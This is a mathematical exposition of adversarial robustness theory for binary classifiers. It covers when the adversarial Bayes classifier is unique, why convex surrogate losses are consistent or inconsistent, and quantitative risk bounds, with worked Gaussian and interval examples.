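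P₀({η̂ > 1/2}ᵋ) ≤ P₀(Aᵋ) ≤ P₀({η̂ ≥ 1/2}ᵋ).

Frank calls {η̂ > 1/2} and {η̂ ≥ 1/2} the minimal and maximal adversarial Bayes classifiers. The names refer to their errors on class −1 under attack. Other optimal classifiers need not lie between these two sets, since labels that make no difference can be chosen freely. In the standard counterexample, the minimal classifier is the empty set and the maximal one is the whole space.

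The largest and smallest class −1 errors differ by P₀*(η* = 1/2). The two classes have equal weight at a tie, so this difference is half the probability of a tie in the attacked data.

The attack that comes with η̂ is also optimal against every surrogate loss, which makes it useful in the proof of consistency.

### The criterion

Frank proved that, for data with a density and ε > 0, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if and only if some optimal attack has

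P*(η* = 1/2) = 0.

This is the condition for ordinary uniqueness of the Bayes classifier, applied to the attacked data.

Suppose first that some optimal attack produces ties with probability zero. The classifier's condition then fixes the label at P*-almost every point, so P₀*(A) is the same for every adversarial Bayes classifier A. By the attacker's condition, P₀*(A) is the class −1 error of A under attack, so the test in the previous section shows that the classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

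Conversely, suppose that the classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Then the minimal and maximal classifiers have the same class −1 error. The gap between their errors is P₀*(η* = 1/2) for the attack that comes with η̂, so ties have probability zero under P₀*. P₁* equals P₀* on the set where η* = 1/2, so ties also have probability zero under P₁*.

The central-interval example, with ε between 1/8 and 1/4, shows how much work this saves. Consider the following attack on the right half of the line, with its mirror image on the left:

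- The −1 examples in [0, 1/4] all move right by ε. They now fill [ε, 1/4 + ε], still with density 1/5.
- The +1 examples in (1/4, 1/4 + ε] spread out to the left until they fill (1/4 − ε, 1/4 + ε]. This is twice the original length, so their density falls from 3/5 to 3/10. The longest move is ε, at the left end.
- The remaining +1 examples stay where they are.

Because ε is at least 1/8, the attack moves all the −1 examples to points where the +1 density is 3/10 or more. η* is 3/5 at those points and 1 everywhere else the attacked data lie. The best classifier against this attack predicts +1 everywhere and has an error of 1/10. Its adversarial risk is also 1/10, so the attack is optimal. The attack produces no ties, so the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

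The interval J = [−1/4 + ε, 1/4 − ε] can take any labels because the attack leaves no data in it, except at its endpoints.

The word "some" in the criterion is necessary because an optimal attack can have ties even when the classifier is unique. Suppose the attack instead spreads out only the +1 examples in (1/4, 1/4 + ε/2], so that they fill (1/4 − ε, 1/4 + ε/2]. They then cover three times their original length, so their density is 1/5, the same as that of the −1 examples. The best reply still has an error of 1/10, so this attack is also optimal. But it creates ties on [ε, 1/4 + ε/2] and its mirror image, which contain 15% of the attacked data at ε = 1/8. The classifier's condition doesn't determine the labels there, but the attacker's condition still forces them to be +1, up to probability zero. To disprove uniqueness, one can show that every optimal attack has ties or find two optimal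 classifiers with different class errors.

The density assumption is necessary too, although Frank left it out when restating the criterion in 2025. One counterexample has a point mass of probability a at −ε with label −1 and another at ε with label +1. The other −1 examples are spread uniformly over [−3ε, −ε), and the other +1 examples uniformly over (ε, 3ε]. As before, every classifier loses at least one of the point masses. To lose nothing else, a classifier must label everything from −4ε up to 0 as −1 and everything from 0 to 4ε as +1. Only 0 itself and points beyond the adversary's reach can take any label, so the classifier is unique up to degeneracy. But an optimal attack must move both point masses to 0, where they form a tie of probability 2a.

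### Two Gaussians

Suppose the two classes are equally common and each is a Gaussian with covariance σ²I, in any dimension. Their means are a distance Δ apart, and the adversary moves each example by at most ε in Euclidean distance. The origin is halfway between the means, and u is the unit vector from the mean of class −1 to the mean of class +1.

For ε < Δ/2, let the adversary move every +1 example by −εu and every −1 example by +εu. The attacked classes are still Gaussians with covariance σ²I, but their means are only Δ − 2ε apart. The lowest possible error on the attacked data is therefore

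Q((Δ/2 − ε)/σ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

The ordinary Bayes classifier is the half-space where u·x > 0. Under attack, it misclassifies a +1 example exactly when u·x ≤ ε. For class +1, u·x is normal with mean Δ/2 and standard deviation σ, so this has probability Q((Δ/2 − ε)/σ). By symmetry, the probability is the same for class −1. The half-space's adversarial risk therefore equals the error forced by the attack, so the half-space and the attack are both optimal. Pydi and Jog proved this result using a pairing of the two classes instead of the explicit shift.

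After the attack, the two classes are equally likely only on the hyperplane u·x = 0. A hyperplane has zero volume and the attacked data have a density, so ties have probability zero. By Frank's criterion, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy for every positive ε below Δ/2.

In this example η̂ has an explicit formula:

η̂(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(Δ − 2ε) u·x/σ²)).

It increases in the direction u and is constant perpendicular to u. In a ball of radius ε, it is therefore lowest at the centre shifted by −εu and highest at the centre shifted by +εu, which are the same shifts the attack makes.

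When ε reaches Δ/2, the adversary can shift both means to the midpoint, so the two classes coincide. Every classifier then has an error of at least 1/2, and always predicting the same label achieves this minimum. The two constant classifiers have different class errors, so uniqueness fails at ε = Δ/2 and for every larger ε. For Δ = 2 and σ = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| ε | Distance between attacked means | Lowest error under attack | Error of the half-space under attack | Unique up to degeneracy? |
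|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.159 | 0.159 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.309 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.691 | no |

By Frank's theorem, the usual convex losses are consistent for this pair of Gaussians when ε is below 1 and inconsistent when ε is 1 or more. The optimal error rises continuously to 1/2, with no jump where consistency is lost. At ε = 1, the half-space and both constant classifiers are optimal, and above 1 the half-space is worse than guessing.

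Frank found the same threshold in one dimension by listing the possible optimal classifiers and comparing their risks. Such a list is much harder to make in higher dimensions, but using the attack avoids the need for one, at least when the classifier is unique.

The argument extends to other norms and to any invertible covariance matrix Σ shared by the two classes. With the means at μ and −μ, Bhagoji and colleagues showed that the adversary can again do no better than shift each class by a constant vector, −z for class +1 and z for class −1. The best z has length at most ε in the adversary's norm and minimises

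α = √((μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)).

The lowest error is Q(α), and a linear classifier achieves it. If α > 0, the attacked classes are equally likely only on a hyperplane, so the classifier is unique up to degeneracy. If α = 0, the attacked classes have the same distribution, and the classifier is not unique. Uniqueness holds exactly when the means are more than 2ε apart in the adversary's norm.

The choice of norm can greatly change the ε an adversary needs to make the classes coincide. Suppose there are 100 coordinates, Σ = I, and every coordinate of the mean is 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1. The means are 2 apart in Euclidean distance, so a Euclidean adversary needs ε = 1. An adversary who can change every coordinate by up to ε needs only ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.05, this adversary already raises the lowest achievable error from 0.159 to 0.309.

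Uniqueness can also fail at large radii for distributions other than Gaussians. Pydi and Jog proved that, for equally common classes, the lowest error under attack is 1/2 exactly when the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the two class distributions, each scaled to total probability 1, is at most 2ε. Both constant classifiers are then optimal but have different class errors, so uniqueness fails if the data has a density. For example, uniqueness fails for any two equally common classes with densities on a bounded region once ε reaches half the region's diameter.

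## Why does a convex loss succeed when the classifier is unique, and how fast?

When the data have a density and the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, the attack associated with η̂ produces ties with probability zero. Frank's proof of consistency starts from this fact. The adversary exploits scores close to zero, which substantially increase the surrogate risk everywhere except near ties, so a function whose surrogate risk is close to the minimum cannot have many of them.

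### Splitting the excess surrogate risk

The excess risk of a function is its risk minus the lowest achievable risk. To analyse it, we need the counterpart of the minimax theorem for surrogate losses, which Frank and Niles-Weed proved:

inf Rφᵋ(f) = max ∫ C∗φ(η′) dP′.

The infimum is over all functions f, and the maximum is over all attacks that move each example by at most ε. Let P₀*, P₁* be an attack that attains the maximum. The excess surrogate risk of any function f is then G + E, where

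G = [∫ Sε(φ(f)) dP₁ − ∫ φ(f) dP₁*] + [∫ Sε(φ(−f)) dP₀ − ∫ φ(−f) dP₀*],

E = ∫ [Cφ(η*, f) − C∗φ(η*)] dP*.

G is how much more loss an adversary who sees f could cause than the fixed attack does. E is the ordinary excess surrogate risk of f on the attacked data. Neither can be negative, so both tend to zero along any minimising sequence. An exact minimiser has G = 0 and E = 0, which are the surrogate versions of the attacker's and the classifier's conditions, so Frank and Niles-Weed call this approximate complementary slackness.

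Small values of G and E do not by themselves imply a small adversarial error. In the standard counterexample with the hinge loss, the function fₙ has G = 1/n and E = 0 but misclassifies every example under attack.

### Away from ties, a good score has a margin

At a point where label +1 has probability η ≥ 1/2 + r, for some r > 0, a score of 1 minimizes the expected hinge loss. A score α between −1 and 1 has an expected loss (2η − 1)(1 − α) above the minimum, so any score of 1/2 or less has an expected loss at least r above the minimum.

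Frank proved a similar statement for every consistent loss. For each r > 0, there are a score αᵣ > 0, with φ(αᵣ) < φ(0), and a number kᵣ > 0 such that, wherever |η − 1/2| ≥ r, any score that does not favour the more likely label by more than αᵣ has an expected loss at least kᵣ above the minimum.

At η = 1/2 + r, every score that minimizes the expected loss is positive because φ is consistent. Raising η adds a multiple of φ(α) − φ(−α) to the expected loss. This difference never increases with α, so the smallest minimizer cannot decrease as η rises. Some positive αᵣ therefore lies below all the minimizers for every η ≥ 1/2 + r. Since the expected loss is continuous in η and α, its value at scores up to αᵣ stays at least a fixed amount above the minimum for all these η. The case η ≤ 1/2 − r follows by symmetry.

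The margin αᵣ may shrink as r does. With the exponential loss, the best score is ½ log(η/(1 − η)), which is 0.20 at η = 0.6 and 0.02 at η = 0.51. With the hinge loss, αᵣ = 1/2 works for every r, and only kᵣ = r shrinks.

### Counting the errors

Take a +1 example that the fixed attack moves from x to x′, and suppose that an adversary who sees f can make f misclassify it. Some score within reach of x is then zero or negative, so the worst loss in the ball around x is at least φ(0). There are four possibilities at x′:

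- **f(x′) ≥ αᵣ.** The loss at x′ is at most φ(αᵣ), so the worst loss in the ball is larger by at least φ(0) − φ(αᵣ). The average of this difference over all examples is G, so it can be this large with probability at most G/(φ(0) − φ(αᵣ)).
- **f(x′) < αᵣ and η*(x′) ≥ 1/2 + r.** The expected loss at x′ is at least kᵣ above the minimum, which can happen with probability at most E/kᵣ.
- **η*(x′) is less than r away from 1/2.** This is the region near ties.
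- **η*(x′) ≤ 1/2 − r.** Label −1 is likelier at x′, so the best classifier for the attacked data also gets this example wrong.

The same count works for −1 examples with the signs reversed. Adding the two classes gives

Rᵋ(f) ≤ R̄(P₀*, P₁*) + P*(|η* − 1/2| < r) + G/(φ(0) − φ(αᵣ)) + E/kᵣ.

The first term on the right is the lowest error on the attacked data, which is at most the lowest adversarial risk. The other three terms therefore bound the excess adversarial error.

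Let f run through a minimising sequence of the surrogate risk, with r fixed. G and E tend to zero, so in the limit the excess error is at most P*(|η* − 1/2| < r). This holds for every r > 0, and as r tends to zero the probability tends to P*(η* = 1/2), which is zero. The sequence therefore also minimises the adversarial classification risk. Frank's proof uses limits throughout but follows the same steps.

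In the standard counterexample, the probability of being near a tie is 1 for every r, so the inequality gives no useful bound. For the non-convex losses with C∗φ(1/2) < φ(0), the near-tie term is unnecessary. Frank and Niles-Weed showed that the best scores for such a loss stay at least a fixed distance from zero for every η, including η = 1/2.

### Data without a density

The argument requires only an attack that is optimal against φ and produces no ties. It does not require a density, which Frank uses one step earlier to deduce the absence of ties from uniqueness.

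The result therefore covers the case Meunier and colleagues had already settled, in which the supports of the two classes are more than 2ε apart, even if they consist of isolated points. No attack can move examples from different classes to the same point, so η′ is 0 or 1 after every attack.

The result also covers some data on which errors are unavoidable. Suppose 60% of the data lies at −ε with label −1 and 40% lies at ε with label +1. The adversary can move everything to 0, where η* = 0.4. The function C∗φ is concave because it is an infimum of linear functions of η, so by Jensen's inequality this attack maximizes ∫ C∗φ(η′) dP′ for every surrogate loss. There are no ties because η* is not 1/2, so the usual convex losses are consistent here. The lowest adversarial error is 0.4.

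### When the lowest error is zero

Consistency means that the error eventually reaches its optimum, but it does not determine how small the excess surrogate risk must be for the error to be acceptable. Frank's paper on surrogate risk bounds addresses this with three bounds on the excess adversarial error.

If some classifier has zero error under attack, then for every f

Rᵋ(f) ≤ Rφᵋ(f)/φ(0).

If the adversary can cause an error on an example, the worst loss in the ball around it is at least φ(0), so the adversarial classification error is at most the surrogate risk divided by φ(0). When some classifier has zero adversarial error, the lowest surrogate risk is also zero. Giving the points that this classifier labels +1 a score of N and the others −N makes the worst loss φ(N) for almost every example, and φ(N) tends to zero as N grows.

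In a simple example, class −1 is uniform on [−1 − δ, −δ] and class +1 is uniform on [δ, 1 + δ]. The lowest adversarial error is zero for every ε up to and including δ. At ε = δ the adversary can move the inner endpoints to the same point, but they have probability zero. For the hinge loss, φ(0) = 1, so an adversarial hinge risk of 0.01 means that at most 1% of examples are misclassified under attack. For the logistic loss, φ(0) = log 2, so an adversarial logistic risk of 0.01 means that at most 1.44% are.

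The inequality holds for any data, but when errors are unavoidable it does not show that the error approaches its optimum. For the hinge loss, C∗φ(η) = 2 min(η, 1 − η), so the lowest adversarial hinge risk is always twice the lowest adversarial error. Even perfect minimisation of the hinge risk would then only guarantee an error of at most twice the optimum.

### When attacked points stay away from ties

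Without an adversary, the relation between surrogate risk and error improves if the labels are never too close to a coin flip. Statisticians call this Massart's noise condition: for some α > 0, |η − 1/2| ≥ α at almost every point. Massart and Nédélec showed in 2006 that it improves the guarantees for learning from a sample. It also makes the excess error at most 1/m times the excess surrogate risk, where

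m = φ(0) − C∗φ(1/2 − α).

This m is the least by which the expected loss of a zero score exceeds the minimum under the condition.

Frank's linear bound applies the condition to the attacked data. If some attack that is optimal against φ satisfies |η* − 1/2| ≥ α at P*-almost every point, and m > 0, then

excess adversarial error ≤ ((3 + √5)/2) · (1/m) · excess adversarial surrogate risk.

Compared with ordinary classification, the constant grows by a factor of about 2.62.

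To prove this, consider again a +1 example that the attack moves from x to x′. An *extra error* occurs if an adversary who sees f can make it misclassify the example but f classifies the example correctly at x′. The excess error consists of these extra errors and the ordinary excess error on the attacked data. By the ordinary bound, the latter is at most 1/m times the excess expected loss at x′. To control the extra errors, Frank chooses a score β > 0 with φ(β) = φ(0) − tm, for some t between 0 and 1, and divides the examples into three regions:

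- **There is no extra error.** The ordinary bound is enough, with a factor of 1/m.
- **There is an extra error and f(x′) ≥ β.** The score is well above zero at x′ but zero or negative somewhere else in the ball. The worst loss therefore exceeds the loss at x′ by at least tm, so 1/(tm) times this difference covers the extra error.
- **There is an extra error and 0 < f(x′) < β.** The worst loss may be barely higher than the loss at x′, as in the standard counterexample. But φ(f(x′)) and φ(−f(x′)) are both at least φ(β), so the expected loss at x′ is at least (1 − t)m above the minimum. This excess has to cover both the extra error and any ordinary excess error, which takes a factor of (1/m)(1 + 1/(1 − t)).

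A larger t helps when the score at x′ is at least β and hurts when the score is below β. The best compromise sets 1/t equal to 1 + 1/(1 − t), which gives t² − 3t + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is t = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.38, and both expressions then equal (3 + √5)/2.

Frank notes that this constant may not be the best possible, and for convex losses it can be lowered to 2. We use the error count from the consistency proof with r = α, so that the near-tie term vanishes, and set αᵣ to the score at which φ is halfway between φ(0) and C∗φ(1/2 − α). The first denominator is then m/2. A smaller score on the correct side has an excess expected loss of at least m/2, and by convexity a score on the wrong side has at least m. So kᵣ can also be m/2, and the excess error is at most 2(G + E)/m.

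For losses with C∗φ(1/2) < φ(0), Frank's bound holds with α = 0, so it needs no condition on the data. One such loss is the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at ρ and remains 0 for larger margins. Frank's bound gives a factor of 5.24 for this loss, but Frank and Niles-Weed had already proved that a factor of 1 is enough. Their proof uses the facts that the loss is never below the 0-1 error and that its lowest adversarial risk equals the lowest adversarial error.

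### Two blocks with noisy labels

Frank illustrates the linear bound with inputs distributed uniformly over two intervals, [−1 − δ, −δ] and [δ, 1 + δ]. The label +1 has probability 1/4 in the left interval and 3/4 in the right one, and the perturbation radius ε is at most δ.

In this example, leaving every input unchanged is an optimal attack. Consider the function that gives every negative point the best score for η = 1/4 and every positive point the best score for η = 3/4. No perturbation can move an input from either block across 0, so none changes the score. (At ε = δ, the inner endpoints can reach 0, but they have probability zero.) The function's adversarial surrogate risk therefore equals the lowest ordinary surrogate risk, and no function can do better under attack.

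So η* = η, and the attacked data satisfy Massart's condition with α = 1/4. The lowest adversarial error is 1/4. Frank's bound gives these factors for three convex losses:

| Loss | φ(0) | C∗φ(1/4) | m | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.2 |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.562 | 0.131 | 20.0 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.866 | 0.134 | 19.5 |

If the adversarial hinge risk is within 0.01 of its optimum, the adversarial error is at most 30.2%, while the optimal error is 25%. For the logistic loss, the same excess risk guarantees only that the error is at most 45%. The gap between these bounds doesn't measure how much better the hinge loss is, because the losses have different scales and a given excess may be easier to reach with one than with the other.

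These factors are larger than the actual ratio in the following example. Suppose f is −1 on the left half-line and alternates between tiny positive and tiny negative scores on the right half-line, so rapidly that an attacker can move any input in the right block to a score of either sign. Under attack, f misclassifies every input in the right block, which raises the error from 1/4 to 5/8. The hinge risk rises from 1/2 to about 3/4. The excess error is therefore about 1.5 times the excess hinge risk, compared with the factor of 5.2 in Frank's bound and 4 in the version with constant 2.

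With label probabilities 1/2 ± α and a general convex loss, the same function gives a ratio of (1/2 + α)/m, where f now takes the best score for that loss, or one close to it, on the left. A factor of order 1/m is therefore unavoidable. This factor grows without limit as α tends to zero, because m tends to φ(0) − C∗φ(1/2), which is zero for a convex loss.

Checking Massart's condition requires knowing an optimal attack, and Frank leaves open which properties of the original data would guarantee the condition. It is not enough for the original data to satisfy it, because an attack can create ties where there were none.

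### When attacked points come close to ties

With two overlapping Gaussians, η* takes values arbitrarily close to 1/2, so Massart's condition fails for every α > 0. Ties still have probability zero, but the speed of convergence depends on how much of the attacked data lies near a tie. Let

h(z) = P*(|η* − 1/2| ≤ z),

and let H be the smallest concave function that is at least h. Since there are no ties, h(0) = 0, and Frank shows that H also starts at zero and is continuous.

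The general bound also uses the function from Bartlett and colleagues' ordinary risk bound,

Ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C∗φ((1 + θ)/2).

Without an adversary, Ψ(excess error) is at most the excess surrogate risk. For the hinge loss Ψ(θ) = θ, and for the exponential loss Ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²). If the excess adversarial surrogate risk is z, and u = Ψ⁻¹(z/6), Frank's bound is

excess adversarial error ≤ 6u + 6√(2e · H(u) · log(1/(2H(u)))).

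This formula applies when H(u) is at most 1/(2e), or about 0.18. For larger H(u), the proof replaces the square root with 1, and the bound then exceeds 6, so it is useless. As z tends to zero, so do u, H(u) and the right-hand side, which gives a second proof of consistency.

Frank uses the same three regions as before, but the threshold β now depends on η*: φ(β) is halfway between φ(0) and C∗φ(η*). Each extra error therefore adds at least half of φ(0) − C∗φ(η*) to the excess loss, and this difference is small near ties. Cauchy–Schwarz separates the total excess loss from a factor that measures how much data lies near ties, which produces the square root. The 6 comes from summing over three regions and two classes, and Frank considers its appearance inside Ψ⁻¹ an artefact of the proof.

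### How much of a Gaussian pair lies near a tie

Take two equally common Gaussian classes with standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, and let D = Δ − 2ε > 0. The shift attack from the previous section leaves the means D apart. Let s be the position along the line through the means, measured from the midpoint. By the formula for η̂ given there,

η* = 1/(1 + exp(−Ds/σ²)),

so η* is within z of 1/2 exactly when |s| ≤ T, where

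T = (σ²/D) log((1/2 + z)/(1/2 − z)) ≈ 4σ²z/D for small z.

The probability of this strip is

h(z) = Q((D/2 − T)/σ) − Q((D/2 + T)/σ).

The density of the attacked data at s = 0 is exp(−D²/(8σ²))/(σ√(2π)). Multiplying it by the width of the strip, 2T, gives the slope of h at zero:

h′(0) = 8σ exp(−D²/(8σ²))/(D√(2π)).

As ε approaches Δ/2, D tends to zero and the slope grows without limit. The density at the midpoint barely changes, but the two attacked classes become so similar that η* stays near 1/2 over an ever wider strip. For Δ = 1 and σ = 1:

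| ε | D | Slope of h at zero | Share of attacked data with η* within 0.01 of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.8 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 15.9 | 16% |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 31.9 | 31% |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 160 | 95% |

At ε = 0.5, where uniqueness fails, the share is 100%.

In Frank's version of this example, the main text gives the shift attack for means less than 2ε apart, but the calculation in the appendix correctly assumes that they are more than 2ε apart. The paper also bounds H(z) by 16σ²z/D, which cannot be right in general because it changes with the unit of length. For σ = 1 and D = 0.5, the coefficient is 32, which is above the true slope of 6.2. If we measure the same data in a unit ten times as long, then σ = 0.1 and D = 0.05. The true slope is still 6.2, but the coefficient falls below it, to 3.2.

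Frank takes h to be concave, so that H = h, whenever Δ ≤ √2σ. Differentiating h shows that concavity requires D ≤ 2σ/√3 (about 1.15σ), which is slightly stricter when ε is small. This does not affect the general bound, and h is concave in every row of the table.

### How loose the general bound is

For Δ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.25, the lowest adversarial error is Q(0.25) = 0.401. If training with the hinge loss brings the adversarial surrogate risk within 0.0001 of its optimum, then u = 0.0001/6 and H(u) is about 0.000103, so Frank's bound on the excess error is 0.414. This guarantees an error of at most 0.815, which is worse than the 0.5 from always predicting the same label. For the exponential loss, the same excess gives a bound of 4.3, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

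The error count from the consistency proof does better here. For the hinge loss with αᵣ = 1/2 and kᵣ = r, it shows that an excess surrogate risk of z implies

excess adversarial error ≤ h(r) + z/r

for every r between 0 and 1/2. Since h is concave, h(r) is at most r·h′(0), and choosing r = √(z/h′(0)) gives a bound of 2√(h′(0)z). At z = 0.0001 this is 0.050, about an eighth of Frank's figure.

Could the excess error really be much larger than the excess hinge risk? In one dimension, with the midpoint at 0, consider a function whose small scores near the midpoint have the wrong signs:

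- f(x) = −1 for x < −w
- f(x) = τ for −w ≤ x ≤ 0
- f(x) = −τ for 0 < x ≤ w
- f(x) = 1 for x > w

Let w = 0.03 and τ > 0 be tiny. The best classifier under attack predicts +1 for x > 0, so it gets +1 examples right when x > 0.25 and −1 examples right when x < −0.25. With f, the adversary can also cause errors on +1 examples between 0.25 and 0.28 and on −1 examples between −0.28 and −0.25. This raises the error by 0.012, but the adversarial hinge risk rises by only about 0.00009, because a score near zero is almost as good as any other where the attacked classes are nearly balanced.

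When w is small, the excess error of this function is about ½√(h′(0)z), where z is its excess hinge risk. This is a quarter of the bound from the error count, so the square root is unavoidable. Frank leaves open whether the general bound is the best possible. In this example, the general bound has the right order up to a logarithmic factor, and most of the gap comes from the constants.

| Excess adversarial hinge risk | Frank's bound on the excess error | Bound from the error count | Excess error of the function above |
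|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.41 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.051 | 0.0050 | 0.0012 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0060 | 0.00050 | 0.00012 |

(The last column adjusts w to match the excess risk in each row.)

Without an adversary, the excess error is never more than the excess hinge risk, so an excess hinge risk of 0.0001 means at most one additional error in 10,000 examples, but under attack it can mean about 120. The gap widens as ε approaches 0.5. At ε = 0.49, the classifier is still unique up to degeneracy and the hinge loss is still consistent, but the same kind of function, with the same excess hinge risk, has an error 6 percentage points above the optimum.

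## What goes wrong when the optimal robust classifier is not unique?

When the adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique, every optimal attack moves a positive share of the data to points where both classes are equally likely. A function can give these points tiny scores of both signs and still come as close as we like to the lowest surrogate risk, while the adversary can use the mixed signs to cause extra classification errors.

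In the standard counterexample, both classes are equally likely at every data point before any perturbation. Frank's paper on uniqueness gives an example where the same failure occurs even though such ties appear only after the adversary perturbs the data.

### A step in the label probabilities

Inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]. Label +1 has probability 1/4 for x ≤ 0 and 3/4 for x > 0. The density of class +1 is therefore 1/8 on the left and 3/8 on the right, and the density of class −1 is the reverse. The ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. It predicts +1 for x > 0 and has an error of 1/4.

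Now let the adversary move inputs by up to ε, and consider a classifier that predicts +1 for x > y, where the threshold y lies between −ε and ε. Under attack it gets +1 examples wrong when x ≤ y + ε and −1 examples wrong when x > y − ε. The errors are

class +1: 1/8 + (3/8)(y + ε),

class −1: 1/8 + (3/8)(ε − y).

The total is 1/4 + 3ε/4 for every such y because moving the threshold to the right loses +1 examples near y + ε and saves −1 examples near y − ε, and both have density 3/8.

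To prove that these thresholds are optimal when ε ≤ 1/3, we need an attack that forces the same error on every classifier. This one does:

| Label | Original position | Move | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | [−1, −2ε] | stretch | [−1, −ε] |
| −1 | (−2ε, 0] | shift right by ε | (−ε, ε] |
| −1 | (0, 1] | squeeze | (ε, 1] |
| +1 | [−1, 0] | squeeze | [−1, −ε] |
| +1 | (0, 2ε] | shift left by ε | (−ε, ε] |
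| +1 | (2ε, 1] | stretch | (ε, 1] |

No example moves further than ε. In the middle interval (−ε, ε], both classes now have density 3/8, so η* = 1/2. To the left of it lie +1 examples with total probability 1/8 and −1 examples with total probability (3/8)(1 − 2ε), so

η* = (1/8) / (1/8 + (3/8)(1 − 2ε)) = 1/(4 − 6ε).

By symmetry, η* = 1 − 1/(4 − 6ε) on the right. For ε ≤ 1/3, the value on the left is at most 1/2, so the best reply predicts −1 on the left and +1 on the right, with an error of 1/8 on each side. The middle contains 3ε/2 of the data, and any labelling is wrong on half of it. The total error is again 1/4 + 3ε/4, so the attack and all the thresholds are optimal.

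The class −1 error is 1/8 + 3ε/4 for the threshold at −ε and 1/8 for the threshold at ε. These optimal classifiers have different class errors, so uniqueness fails for every positive ε up to 1/3. It also fails for larger ε, because the lowest error reaches 1/2 at ε = 1/3 and cannot decrease as the adversary gets stronger, so both constant classifiers are optimal from ε = 1/3 on.

Frank points out that the threshold at 0 is optimal both with and without the adversary when ε ≤ 1/3, so requiring robustness doesn't reduce accuracy here. The original data also satisfy Massart's condition, since η is always 1/4 away from 1/2, but the data never satisfy it after an optimal attack. The two blocks with noisy labels in the previous section had the same label probabilities, but a gap of at least 2ε between the blocks kept the adversary from mixing them, and convex losses were consistent.

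### A thin stripe with the wrong label

For ε < 1/3, consider the classifier that assigns +1 to every point above ε and to a thin stripe from −ε to −ε + δ, where δ is much smaller than ε. The set labeled +1 contains (ε, ∞) and is contained in (−ε, ∞), so this classifier lies between two optimal ones.

Under attack it has the weaknesses of both. Every +1 example with x ≤ 2ε can reach a point labelled −1, because the stripe is too narrow to contain a whole ε-ball. Every −1 example with x > −2ε can reach either the stripe or the region beyond ε. The error on each class is therefore 1/8 + 3ε/4, and the total is

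1/4 + 3ε/2.

At ε = 0.1 this is 40%, while the lowest possible error is 32.5%. The width of the stripe makes no difference. With δ = 0.001 the stripe contains one input in 2,000, and without an attack the classifier's error is about 27.5%, not far above the best possible 25%.

If the stripe starts at c, the excess error is 3(ε − c)/8, which falls from 3ε/4 at c = −ε to zero as the starting point moves right toward ε.

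To turn this classifier into a sequence of functions, let a be a best score for the label probability on the right, 1 − 1/(4 − 6ε). For the logistic loss, a = log(3 − 6ε), which is 0.88 at ε = 0.1. Then let fₙ be

- −a for x ≤ −ε
- 1/n on the stripe
- −1/n on the rest of the middle interval
- a for x > ε.

With the usual cut-off at zero, fₙ predicts +1 exactly where the bad classifier does, so its error under attack is 1/4 + 3ε/2 for every n.

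To find its surrogate risk, we first replace the scores in the middle with zero. The lowest score that a +1 example can reach is then −a if x ≤ 0, zero if 0 < x ≤ 2ε, and a if x > 2ε. The attack in the table moves those examples to points with exactly these scores. The same holds for −1 examples and the highest score they can reach. Each of these scores, including zero at the ties, is also a best reply to η*. The function with zeros in the middle therefore minimises the adversarial surrogate risk.

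Changing the zeros to ±1/n affects only the examples that the attack moves to the middle. Each of them can reach a score with the wrong sign, so its worst loss rises from φ(0) to φ(−1/n). Once 1/n is below a, the excess surrogate risk is

(3ε/2)(φ(−1/n) − φ(0)),

which tends to zero as n grows. For the logistic loss with n = 100:

| ε | Lowest error under attack | Error of fₙ under attack | Excess logistic risk of fₙ |
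|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.288 | 0.325 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.400 | 0.00075 |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.0015 |
| 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.0023 |

Once ε exceeds 1/6, fₙ does worse than a classifier that ignores the input, which has an error of 1/2.

At ε = 0.1 the lowest logistic risk is 0.6189, and fₙ has a risk of 0.6197. Some optimal classifiers look worse by this measure. The next table keeps the scores outside the middle fixed and varies those inside it:

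| Scores in the middle, ε = 0.1 | Excess logistic risk | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 throughout | 0.0139 | 0.325 |
| 0.01 throughout | 0.000002 | 0.325 |
| 0.01 on the stripe, −0.01 elsewhere | 0.00075 | 0.400 |

The function in the first row is a good robust classifier, but its excess surrogate risk is more than 18 times that of the bad function in the last row. The good function classifies half of the tied examples correctly with some confidence and the other half incorrectly with the same confidence, and a strictly convex loss rises more on the errors than it falls on the successes. The surrogate risk here falls mainly when the scores in the middle shrink toward zero, and their signs have little effect on it.

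### The general construction

Frank (2024) used functions of this kind to prove the second half of the consistency theorem, that convex losses are not consistent when the data distribution has a density and the adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique.

The proof starts from the function η̂ and the optimal attack that comes with it. Let T be the set where η̂ = 1/2. The minimal classifier {η̂ > 1/2} and the maximal classifier {η̂ ≥ 1/2} are both optimal, but the minimal one assigns −1 to all of T and the maximal one assigns +1. In the step example, T is the middle interval.

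We first need a labelling of T that is not optimal. Since uniqueness fails, the minimal and maximal classifiers have different class −1 errors. For data with a density, they are therefore not equivalent up to degeneracy, so some measurable set B between them is not optimal. As in the earlier proof about equivalence, we can get such a set by labelling the rational points of T as +1 and the rest of T as −1.

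Where η̂ ≠ 1/2, let fₙ(x) be the smallest score that minimises the expected loss at label probability η̂(x). On T, let fₙ be 1/n at points of B and −1/n elsewhere.

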